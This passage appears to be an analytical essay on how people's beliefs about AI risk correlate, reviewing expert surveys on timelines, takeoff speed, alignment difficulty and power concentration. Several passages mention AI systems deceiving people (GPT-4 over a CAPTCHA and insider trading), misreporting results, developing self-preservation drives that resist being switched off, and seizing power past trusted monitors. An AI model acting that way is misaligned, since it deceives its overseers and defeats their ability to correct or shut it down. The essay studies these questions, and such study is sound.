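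Heninger took Christiano to believe that short timelines and fast takeoff are anti-correlated, and cited this as an example of people disagreeing about which answers should go together. Kokotajlo replied that the two are positively correlated. In his view, timelines depend mainly on how much training AGI requires. The more it requires, the later AGI will arrive and the more gradually AI will progress the rest of the way. He accepted that a slow takeoff speeds up research, but thought this effect was too weak to reverse the correlation. He also recalled Christiano saying that AGI by 2030 would probably mean a very fast takeoff. If he remembered correctly, the two mostly agree.

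Both claims can be true because Christiano's holds the difficulty of building AGI fixed and Kokotajlo's doesn't. Suppose AGI is either easy or hard to build:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy | 2030 | 2029 |
| AGI is hard | 2045 | 2040 |

In both rows, a slow takeoff brings AGI sooner, as Christiano says. But suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI is easy if takeoff is fast, and an 80% chance that it is hard if takeoff is slow. AGI then arrives on average in 2033 with a fast takeoff and in about 2038 with a slow one. In this case, learning that takeoff will be fast should make you expect AGI sooner, even though a fast takeoff delays it.

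Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives another reason to agree with Kokotajlo. AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software is the fastest of these feedback loops and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff would probably be fast and driven mainly by software improvements.

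Other arguments link short timelines to a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out a political argument that a gradual takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, because only a few companies are at the frontier and they can coordinate more easily now than later. Another argument is that if AGI takes decades, a great deal of computing power will have accumulated, and the first AGI could use it all at once. Kokotajlo, who was confident in 2022 that short timelines and fast takeoff go together, has more recently said he is unsure because of this hardware argument.

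The reason timelines are short also matters. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that short timelines can go with a softer takeoff, but that shortening them by investing more money would probably make takeoff faster. So someone could, without contradiction, hope that AGI turns out to be near and oppose every attempt to make it arrive sooner.

People's definitions of AGI may matter as much as any of this. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that many people who aren't worried about extinction now expect AGI very soon but a very slow takeoff. They think AI that automates scientists' intellectual work will speed up technological progress only modestly, or just maintain its old pace. People who expect a fast takeoff think such AI will become vastly superhuman within months and then produce centuries' worth of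 technology within months, weeks or days. Cotra adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean something milder by the term, which lengthens the takeoff they forecast. A survey that let people use their own definitions could therefore find that short timelines go with slow takeoff, even though Cotra thinks a slower takeoff probably means longer timelines.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show that timelines and takeoff speed can move separately. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project slightly shortened its timelines. It also began to model the time needed to train new systems before they can benefit from better software, which made its forecast takeoff somewhat slower. Overall, the arguments favour a modest positive link between short timelines and fast takeoff, but the link is too weak for a person's answer to one question to settle the other.

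### Timelines and the difficulty of alignment

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) divides the case for existential risk into claims about capabilities and a claim about motivations. The capability claims are that people can build a machine far better than humans at whatever is useful for taking over the world, and that they can do so in the not-too-distant future. The motivation claim is that, unless people align the machine's goals with their own, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

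He supports the claim about motivations partly with the orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. If the thesis is true, evidence that AI will soon be very capable is not evidence about what goals it will have. For example, improving benchmark scores should shorten your timelines without changing your view of how hard alignment is.

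Timelines affect whether researchers solve alignment before AGI arrives. Suppose two people both think the problem needs between 0 and 40 more years of research, with every length equally likely. One expects AGI in four years and the other in twenty. The first should give a 10% chance that researchers finish in time and the second 50%, though they agree about the difficulty. Answers to a survey question about whether "alignment will be solved" will therefore correlate with timelines in a way that answers about difficulty would not.

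Forethought thinks that AI takeover is probably less likely on longer timelines, partly because AGI in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027 would allow eight to eighteen more years of progress in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity. Takeoff speed also matters, because the most practical safeguards use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and train stronger ones. If capabilities jump, the weaker systems may be too far behind to help.

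A weaker argument suggests that short timelines should go with *easier* alignment. If AGI comes soon, it will probably be similar to today's systems, which learn from human writing and so acquire a detailed understanding of human values. That understanding may make it easier to train them to act on those values. A system that had learned only by winning strategy games would probably be harder to align. Forethought calls this the most convincing argument against its own conclusion.

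Poor alignment could slow AI progress. One of the three forecasters in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* thinks "epistemics and alignment" may limit how soon AI can replace a company's programmers. An AI that misreports its results is less useful for research, however capable it is. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard therefore has a small reason to expect AGI later. Nora thinks alignment is very hard but expects AGI by 2030. Her views are consistent, but neither supports the other much.

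### Alignment difficulty and the competence of governments

Evidence about alignment has little in common with evidence about governments. The first comes from experiments on trained systems, and the second from the history of regulation and arms control. If a promising training method failed, that would be no reason to expect less of the United States Congress.

The speed of AI progress indirectly connects the failure of alignment research with the failure of regulation, because rapid progress leaves both researchers and legislators less time. Suppose rapid and slow progress are equally likely, and nothing except speed connects the two failures. Suppose also that alignment research and regulation each have a 70% chance of failing if progress is rapid and a 40% chance if it is slow. Each then has a 55% chance of failing overall. Learning that regulation had failed would raise the chance that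 alignment research fails from 55% to 59%. A shared dependence on speed thus justifies a correlation, but only a small one with numbers like these.

Another link runs in the opposite direction, because governments have more reason to act if alignment is hard and the failures are visible. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one thought that such restraint by companies would replace government action. On either view, regulation should be more likely if AI is more dangerous or companies are less responsible, but Nora expects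 dangerous AI and passive governments.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models. So a person could think that governments act quickly and still give a low answer to the survey's question.

Nora believes that governments will do *too little*, and how much is enough depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is fairly easy, requiring companies to test their systems might be enough. If it takes decades, governments might have to agree on a long international slowdown and enforce it. So a person who thinks alignment is hard should be more pessimistic about whether governments will do enough, though not about how competent they are.

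An effective government slowdown would also delay AGI, so people who expect weak governments have some reason to expect AGI sooner. The AI Futures Project now removes this link from its forecasts by assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Many surveys don't specify this assumption, so their respondents' timelines will partly reflect their views of government.

### Misalignment, misuse and power concentration

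Several AI risks share causes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. The five they thought would probably cause the most severe harm within five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. The first two plausibly make the others worse. A very capable system is more useful to a terrorist or a would-be dictator and more dangerous if it escapes control, and companies racing each other have less time to guard against these dangers. But the ranking doesn't show whether the experts who rated one of these risks highly also rated the others highly.

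Misalignment and power concentration are especially closely connected. *AI-enabled coups*, an analysis of how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that its scenarios mostly also work if AI seizes power for itself. In both cases, AI systems with a hidden purpose gain control of important institutions, and the difference is whether a person gave them that purpose. Many of the safeguards are therefore the same, including monitoring AI systems and protecting their training from tampering. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also recommends alignment audits, which could reveal that someone has trained an AI to advance their own interests. Someone who expects companies to neglect these safeguards has reason to worry about both dangers.

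Success at alignment could make a human power grab easier. A dictator who relies on AI instead of soldiers needs AI that obeys, and some alignment research aims to make AI obedient. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* worried mainly about the people whom such an AI's controllers don't represent. If the controller were the head of a technology company, that would be almost everybody. By this argument, people who are optimistic about alignment should worry more about power concentration than pessimists do.

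Human extinction and indefinite rule by a small group also can't both happen. Nora puts extinction by 2100 above 50%, so she must put the chance of such rule below 50%. She can still expect a group to seize a state before humanity goes extinct. Another reader of *AI-enabled coups* suggested that a human takeover might even prevent an AI takeover, by ending the race that makes one likely.

Forethought's two estimators, Mia and Will, show how such considerations can cancel out. They considered three dates for the full automation of AI research and assumed that AI doesn't take over. Mia's rough figures are below. "Dominance" means a decisive strategic advantage over every other country, and a "coup" leaves fewer than 20 people in control of nearly all the world's resources.

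| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of US dominance | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Chance of a coup, given US dominance | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Chance of Chinese dominance | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Overall risk of extreme power concentration | 24% | 20% | 25% |

Mia thinks that if the United States becomes dominant, a coup there is about three times as likely on the shortest timeline as on the longest. She also thinks US dominance is more likely on the shortest timeline, so her overall risk of a US coup falls from about 19% on the 2027 timeline to about 2% on the 2045 one. But she thinks China is more likely to dominate if AI research takes longer to automate, and she puts the chance of extreme power concentration under Chinese dominance at about 50%. Her total risk of extreme power concentration is therefore almost the same for 2027 and 2045. Will's own estimates are 20% for both dates and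 13.5% for 2035. Both stress that these are guesses, but the estimates show that someone can think AI arriving soon makes a US coup much more likely without making it much more likely overall that a few people will take over.

Their estimates for other catastrophes, mainly war and biological weapons, increase with longer timelines, from 3% to 5% for Mia and from 1.5% to 4.5% for Will. With longer timelines, more people gain access to dangerous biological knowledge before very advanced AI can provide a defence, and there are more years in which great powers might fight. Cybercrime seems to be a greater risk with shorter timelines, since the panel expected rapid progress to increase it. So someone with short timelines has reason to worry more about cybercrime and less about biological weapons.

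### Present harms and extinction

Some people who work on AI's present harms, such as bias, deepfakes and invasions of privacy, regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Meredith Whittaker, for example, called existential risk from AI a "ghost story", according to Häggström. The two concerns compete only if the attention available for AI's problems is fixed. Worry about extinction could instead lead people to take AI more seriously overall, which would also help work on present harms.

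Häggström cites two preliminary studies that favour this second possibility. One found that work on present harms gained attention and resources during 2023, after open letters about extinction were widely publicised. Many other things happened that year, so the letters may not have been the cause. The other was an experiment in which people who first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of addressing present harms. It didn't test whether reading about present harms makes people more or less concerned about extinction.

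Competition for attention affects what people should work on, not what will happen. Bias in a hiring system is bad whether or not AI later kills everyone, and it is weak evidence about extinction because it usually comes from the training data, not from an AI pursuing its own goals. Deception is better evidence, and the concern is that a more capable model might deceive people systematically. Häggström mentions tests in which GPT-4 showed signs of deceiving people, once over a CAPTCHA and once over insider trading. On this evidence, people should connect extinction with deception much more than with bias or energy use.

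Beliefs about catastrophes of different sizes are also logically linked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. An AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population by then would also count, so a person must think the smaller event at least as likely as the larger one. But a high probability for the smaller event doesn't imply a high probability for the larger. The median expert gave 62% to the smaller event and only 1% to 5%, depending on speed, to the larger one by 2050. Most of these experts evidently expect serious accidents and attacks but don't expect them to become a global catastrophe.

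The public's median for the smaller event was 35%, much lower than the experts'. Yet in the panel's previous survey, only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. The public was gloomier about AI in general but less likely to expect a specific disaster, so people's general attitude to AI needn't determine their forecasts.

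### Forecasts and policy preferences

People who agree on every forecast can still want different policies. Suppose two people think that a five-year pause in AI development would reduce the chance of extinction from 5% to 4%, and that advanced AI would prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. With about 8 billion people alive, the lower extinction risk saves 80 million lives on average, but the delay leads to 100 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore oppose the pause, while someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent should probably support it.

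Values also affect whether delay is attractive. Forethought expects authoritarian countries to control more of the future if AGI comes later, and counts this as a disadvantage of delay. Someone who cared less about which country leads would object less to a delay. Mia puts the chance that enough people with good enough values have power in the 2035 case at 65%, while Will puts it at 19.5%. Will gives some weight to the idea that only a narrow set of values is good enough. Both still conclude that, if AI doesn't take over, the future is most valuable in the 2035 case.

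Even with the same values, a high p(doom) doesn't automatically justify a pause. According to *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a pause can let unused potential for rapid improvement build up, making takeoff faster when work resumes. A very worried person who accepts this might oppose a pause. The case for a pause also depends on takeoff speed. As Planned Obsolescence notes, an extra year or two to absorb new technology would be valuable if AI is about to produce centuries' worth of it, but people who expect no takeoff have little to gain from slowing down.

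The same policy can also appeal to people with different fears. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that if evidence of misalignment remains weak, a slowdown might be easier to argue for as a way to prevent coups. Fear of a coup doesn't determine which policy someone supports, though, since a leader who worries that a rival will use AI to seize power may want either to slow everyone down or to develop powerful AI first. Some correlation between p(doom) and support for a pause is therefore reasonable, but if one predicted the other almost perfectly, there would be reason to suspect that people are adopting the two together.

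The table sorts the main pairs by how far the direct evidence connects them.

| Link | Pair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Timelines and p(doom) by a near date | A catastrophe from AGI requires AGI to arrive first |
| Strong | Speed of AI progress and catastrophe from AI | Society has less time to adapt; the experts' medians differ about fivefold |
| Strong | Short timelines and failure to solve alignment in time | Researchers have fewer years |
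| Strong, in one direction | High p(doom) and expecting smaller AI disasters | A catastrophe would also count as a smaller disaster |
| Weak | Timelines and p(doom) by 2100, or with no date | Most people expect AGI eventually, so only the effect of speed remains |
| Weak | Alignment difficulty and governments doing too little | A harder problem requires stronger action, but visible failures encourage it |
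| Weak | p(doom) and support for a pause | Values matter, and a pause could backfire |
| Disputed | Short timelines and fast takeoff | Kokotajlo's training requirements against Christiano's earlier research gains and piled-up computing power |
| Disputed | Misalignment and power concentration | Shared causes and safeguards, but obedient AI helps a dictator |
| Disputed | Short timelines and misuse | Rapid progress increases cybercrime, but longer timelines spread biological knowledge |
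| Nearly independent | Timelines and how hard alignment is | Capability is not evidence about goals |
| Nearly independent | Alignment difficulty and how competent governments are | The evidence comes from different subjects, with a small link through speed |
| Nearly independent | Bias in today's systems and extinction | Bias is poor evidence that AI will pursue its own goals |

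## How strongly the beliefs correlate in surveys

The surveys so far allow only a rough comparison between how strongly people's beliefs about AI risk correlate and how strongly they should. AI experts' beliefs cluster, but the clearest cluster consists partly of statements that mean nearly the same thing, and very few respondents work on AI safety.

### Measuring a bundle

The basic tool is a table with one correlation for each pair of questions, so nine questions give 36 correlations. Researchers often summarize the table with the share of the variation that the first principal component captures, which was 44.2% in Cullen's political data.

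This share has a simple formula when every pair of questions correlates equally. Put the k questions on scales where each has a variance of 1, so that the total variance is k. If every pair correlates at r, the best combination weights all the questions equally, and its variance is 1 + (k − 1)r. Its share of the total is therefore

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With nine questions, the share rises from 11% when r is 0 to Cullen's 44% when r is 0.37. With r still at 0.37, the share would fall from 69% with two questions to 38% with a hundred, so shares from surveys of very different lengths aren't comparable.

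Very different correlation tables can also produce the same share. The first component captures 38% of the variation if all nine questions correlate at 0.3, or if five correlate with each other at 0.6 and the other four are unrelated to everything. In the first case, someone like Nora would be only loosely typical. In the second, people who shared one of her views on the five correlated questions would strongly tend to share the others, but their answers to the remaining four questions would be unrelated.

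Noise in people's answers makes their beliefs look less correlated than they are. Caplan's *Plus Noise!* compares a single political opinion to a single SAT question, which is a poor measure of ability even though the whole test is a fairly good one. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, opinions on gun control and abortion correlate at only 0.02. Self-described ideology correlates more strongly with both, at 0.11 with gun control and 0.22 with abortion. If ideology were the only thing connecting the two issues, they should correlate at 0.11 × 0.22, or about 0.02, which is what the survey found.

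Those figures are therefore compatible with a single political dimension, but its influence on opinion could be weak, or strong and hidden by noisy answers. If half the variation in each of two answers is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 will show up as 0.25. The figures are also far below Cullen's correlations for similar issues in the same country, so how strongly beliefs correlate can depend heavily on who answers and how the questions are asked.

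### Field's survey of AI experts

The most direct evidence on AI comes from Field, who found the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" groupings. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers in a Cambridge fellowship. The fellowship supplied most of the safety researchers in his sample.

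To write his questions, Field took 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to the case for existential risk. He used the language model Claude to extract their main objections, and turned the nine most common into statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These were the average ratings:

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
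|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs, now or in future, may be moral patients | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| 5. Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| 6. We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
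| 7. Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers differ most from the others on the off switch and on whether people overstate the risks. But there were very few of them, probably seven, judging by their nine averages, which are all multiples of one-seventh. The industry group probably had fourteen people.

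Field then drew a network, with a line between two answers if r was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. He included the five statements with the strongest correlations (4, 5, 6, 7 and 9) and respondents' preferences about when to build AGI. Statements 4, 5 and 6 made up the "tool" cluster, and 7 and 9 the "agent" cluster. With 111 respondents, chance alone should produce a correlation above 0.25 in fewer than one of the 36 pairs of statements, so most of the links are probably real. Some could still be weak. At r = 0.25, knowing someone's answer to one evenly split yes-or-no question would let you guess their answer to another correctly 62.5% of the time.

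The two clusters may also be opposite ends of a single scale from unworried to worried. Field's rule, taken literally, leaves out negative correlations, however strong, so the two ends could look like separate worldviews. For example, people who think the risks are overstated will tend to disagree that researchers should be concerned about them, but a diagram of positive links would show no line between those statements.

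Several of the linked statements nearly restate one another. Statements 5 and 9 are both about whether catastrophic risk deserves to be taken seriously, but in opposite directions. Statements 4 and 7 are both about whether advanced AIs will have drives of their own, since self-preservation is a drive. That leaves about three separate claims, which are that the risk is serious, that AIs will have drives, and that people may be unable to switch them off. These claims support one another, because an AI with a drive to survive has a reason to resist being switched off, and an AI that can resist is more dangerous. We would expect this cluster from anyone who reasoned consistently about AI agents, so it is little evidence of a general factor of doom. Such a factor would be easier to spot in beliefs about governments, misuse, power concentration or takeoff speed, which the nine statements don't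 cover.

The respondents didn't treat the near-restatements as identical, though. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is real but smaller than the headlines suggest could reasonably do so.

Views about the off switch also correlated with views about how soon to build AGI. People who wanted AGI soon rated "we can always just turn off our AIs" 3.4 on average, while people who never wanted it built rated it 1.8. That 1.6-point gap is larger than the standard deviation of all answers to the statement (1.32). People may be reasoning soundly from a forecast to a preference, since trusting the off switch is a good reason to be relaxed about building AGI. But people who want AGI for other reasons may also find the off switch more reassuring than they should.

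The belief that some AIs may be moral patients, whose welfare matters for its own sake, was the exception. Field reports that it hardly correlated with the others, so knowing whether an expert sees AI as a tool or an agent does little to predict whether they hold it. This is a little surprising, because one might expect people who think AIs will have goals and drives to take their welfare more seriously. Overall, 57% agreed and 21% disagreed. Field describes support as similar across professions, although the few safety researchers averaged a full point higher than everyone else.

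Field also found that people who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were more worried. Familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AIs with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as survival) correlated at −0.23 with the view that risks are overstated. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors), 15% trusted the off switch, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The correlation would look the same if people who were already worried went on to read about AI safety.

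### How a sample can create or hide a correlation

Field's survey combines professions with different average views, which can produce a correlation by itself. Suppose that, within each profession, answers about the off switch were unrelated to answers about whether risks are overstated. Safety researchers would still average about 1.6 points lower than everyone else on the off switch question and 1.8 points lower on the question about overstated risks. Because they made up about one in eleven respondents, these differences alone would produce a correlation of about 0.15. If they had made up half the sample, with the same averages, the correlation would have been about 0.34. So a correlation in a mixed sample is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports it within each profession.

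The habit of agreeing with whatever a survey proposes has a similar effect. If it accounts for a fifth of the variation in each answer, two unrelated statements will correlate at 0.2. It also weakens the negative correlation between statements that contradict each other. Field's three "tool" statements all favour the sceptics and his two "agent" statements both favour the worried, so this habit would strengthen the correlations within each group and make the two groups look less opposed. He included statements worded in both directions, so it is possible to check for the problem. Asking for probabilities instead of agreement would avoid most of it.

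Surveys that people choose to answer can overstate or understate the correlation between beliefs. Suppose two beliefs are independent and each splits the population evenly, so half the population gives matching answers, either both worried or both unworried. If people with matching answers are twice as likely to reply, because they feel more strongly about the subject, the survey will show a correlation of 0.33.

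Now suppose that people join the field of AI safety if and only if they think AGI is near, alignment is hard, or both. In a survey of those who joined, the two beliefs would have a correlation of −0.5, because anyone who lacks one of them must have the other. A survey of safety researchers could therefore make the beliefs in a bundle look less correlated than they are among people in general.

A narrow range of opinion among respondents also weakens the measured correlation. If timelines and p(doom) correlate at 0.5 in a broad population, and a survey reaches only people whose timelines are half as spread out, the correlation in the survey will be about 0.28. Very small samples also give imprecise estimates. A correlation of 0.5 among seven people has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.9.

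### Whether the same experts rate every risk high

If general pessimism drives beliefs about AI, an expert who rates one AI risk as severe should tend to rate the others as severe too. The June 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* seems well suited to testing this, since 272 experts took part and it covers 24 risks, from toxic content to misalignment. Its averages are generally high. Experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions, where a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society. The five risks with the highest average severity all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

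The same averages can come from very different sets of ratings. Suppose one expert rates misalignment 5 and power concentration 2, while another rates them 2 and 5. Both risks average 3.5, and the ratings are perfectly negatively correlated. If the first expert had instead rated both risks 5 and the second both 2, the averages would be the same but the correlation would be perfectly positive.

The design also makes the correlation hard to calculate, because experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about. The number who knew about a given risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 125 for misalignment and 80 for power concentration. If knowing about misalignment were unrelated to knowing about power concentration, only about 37 people would have rated both. A correlation of 0.3 among 37 people has a 95% confidence interval from about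 zero to 0.57. Experts may also be especially worried about the risks they have chosen to study, which could raise the average ratings for all 24 risks without any one person being worried about everything.

All the experts were asked to pick the three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Their choices varied widely. Only 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% picked power concentration, the second most common. This shows that they disagree about priorities, but not whether experts who worry more about one risk also worry more about the others, because even someone who thinks all 24 risks are terrible has to pick three.

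The researchers have published their data, so others could calculate the correlations between pairs of risks that enough of the same experts rated. The first of the three rounds would be best for this, because after it experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own, which made their later answers less independent.

A correlation between risks, even a strong one, doesn't have to come from mood, and that includes the correlation between AI, nuclear and biological risks in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked forecasters to explain how much of the total risk of global catastrophe comes from AI. Some answered that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. For them, worrying about AI is a reason to worry about the other risks. Others thought that several routes remained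 dangerous without AI.

### Larger panels of forecasters

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better suited to the question, because many of the same people answer repeated surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three rounds, with 339 experts. About half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so there was plenty of disagreement that could correlate across questions. However, the paper mainly compares groups of people one question at a time and leaves the causes of the disagreement for later work.

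The comparisons do suggest that mixing professions isn't a serious problem in this panel. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Whatever divides these experts, it isn't mainly their profession. (Safety researchers weren't one of the four groups.)

Some evidence also suggests that people don't simply expect more or less of AI in every field. Superforecasters generally predicted slower progress than experts. For example, their median forecast was that autonomous vehicles would provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 20% for the experts. But superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 45% of the sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while the experts expected 25%. The public predicted less progress than experts in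 71% of forecasts, yet gave slightly more weight to the scenario of rapid progress overall (26% against 23%). These are differences between groups, so individuals' beliefs could still be closely correlated.

The last pair of figures may also reflect a confusing question. titotal, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the survey asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, not how likely rapid progress was. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening, and expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 20% to say so if it doesn't, should answer about 36%. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, and others probably did too. Murphy and colleagues corrected the wording of their report. When respondents interpret a question differently, the extra noise will usually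 weaken any correlation between their answers and their other beliefs.

The panel's answers also changed over time. In 2025, and again nine months later, its members forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where the credit card is a 7, electricity an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went more than a point higher and 11% more than a point lower. Some had surely changed their minds, since AI had advanced and the averages rose. But if the decreases were partly noise, correlations based on one answer per person to each question will be too low.

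In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people with shorter timelines also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for 2025. It makes sense to hold these beliefs together, since both concern the speed of progress. The sample was narrow. Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Ninety percent of respondents expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2040, and three-quarters put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction above 10%, so the survey could hardly show how the beliefs of people like Victor fit together.

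### Extinction and present harms

If worrying about extinction makes people neglect present harms, the two concerns should be negatively correlated in surveys. The best evidence comes from experiments, which instead test whether raising one concern lowers the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to stories of existential risk from AI. The participants became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms.

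So one concern doesn't seem to displace the other in the same person, at least not right away. According to the review, this leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that public attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. Neither finding shows whether the people who worry most about extinction also worry most about present harms. Both concerns could grow over the same period among different people.

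A positive correlation seems likely among the public, since Clearer Thinking found that one factor dominated people's answers about 16 concerns. Experts may be more divided. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent answered that the pressing danger was unethical corporations, not an evil AI. Another said people wrongly expect the danger to come from rogue AI rather than from slow harm to society, such as fake news and rising inequality. These two evidently saw the concerns as competing, but a few selected comments can't show how common that view is.

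### Safety researchers themselves

Heninger's suspicion was about people who think a lot about AI risk, but there is very little data on them. Field's survey included about seven safety researchers. Heninger's spot checks covered machine-learning researchers, and nobody appears to have asked people who work on safety his nine questions.

The best available source is the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Respondents gave the year by which they thought AGI was 50% likely, with AGI defined as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. They also gave the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answers were 2033 and 25%, but the probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%.

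The two answers had a correlation of −0.25, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk. Judging by the spread of the answers, someone who expected AGI five years earlier than a colleague would put the risk about eight percentage points higher on average. The relationship is weak, and with 59 people the 95% interval runs from −0.48 to just above zero. A weak relationship is also about what the direct evidence would justify, since nearly everyone at the summit expected AGI well before 2100.

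The true relationship may be stronger, because respondents understood the questions differently and their timelines fell within a narrow range. Some didn't count it as disempowerment if AIs ran the world according to human values. Others gave later dates because the definition of AGI included manual jobs, and one said their dates would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work. Half the timeline answers fell between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, by one commenter's reading of its graph. That survey asked about the full automation of work, which is a harder milestone, but the difference is still very large.

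Timelines seemed to matter more for what people wanted to do. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more of the field's resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. One commenter thought the question was ambiguous, because some people may have voted to expand everything while others assumed a fixed budget.

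The summit's attendees were also a selected group. The same commenter thought the organisers had invited people who mostly shared one outlook, representing perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that the event selected for people focused on existential risk but thought they held a wide range of views. Another commenter named five groups outside that outlook, including MIRI and Pause AI, and an attendee judged that about half of the five were decently represented. If the missing groups hold more extreme views, including them could strengthen the correlation considerably, partly because mixing groups with different average views can itself raise a correlation.

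A proper test of Heninger's suspicion would need many more respondents than the summit survey had. Reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.2 from the 0.37 typical of Cullen's political questions takes about 230 people, nearly four times as many. The analysis would also have to account for very uneven answers. In the 2022 tournament, excluding seven people who answered zero, 90% of the forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 lay between less than one in a million and 37%. If the analysis used raw percentages, a few very worried people would largely determine r, and the difference between one in a million and one in a thousand would barely affect it. Ranking the answers from lowest to highest before correlating them would avoid this.

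## Signs that a belief marks group membership

If people's beliefs about AI correlate more strongly than the direct links between the questions justify, something else must be connecting them. It may be mood or the people they spend time with. An *identity marker* is a belief that someone holds largely because it shows which group they belong to. People rarely recognise their own identity markers, so asking them directly won't help much, but an outsider can look for four signs.

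A belief may mark group membership if membership predicts it better than the person's own premises do. Suppose that, among people who agree about timelines, takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, those who attend AI safety meetups expect governments to fail far more often than those who don't. Their views on those three questions can't fully explain the difference. But the people at the meetups may have read the same evidence about governments, or they may have joined because they already thought this way. Membership can also look like the better predictor when it has no influence on the belief, because the survey measures premises badly. Suppose a single premise correlates at 0.8 with a belief and at 0.6 with joining a group, and nothing else connects the belief to membership. If people's survey answers correlate at only 0.5 with their real view of the premise, those answers will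 correlate with the belief at 0.40, while membership will correlate with it at 0.48.

Another possible sign is that people who hold one belief tend to accept a second in one community but reject it in another. If the first belief is evidence for the second, people who hold the first should lean towards the second wherever they live and whoever their friends are. The reversal may still be reasonable if the relevant facts differ between places. For example, people who think AI is dangerous might expect strict rules in a country with a capable government and no rules in a country without one.

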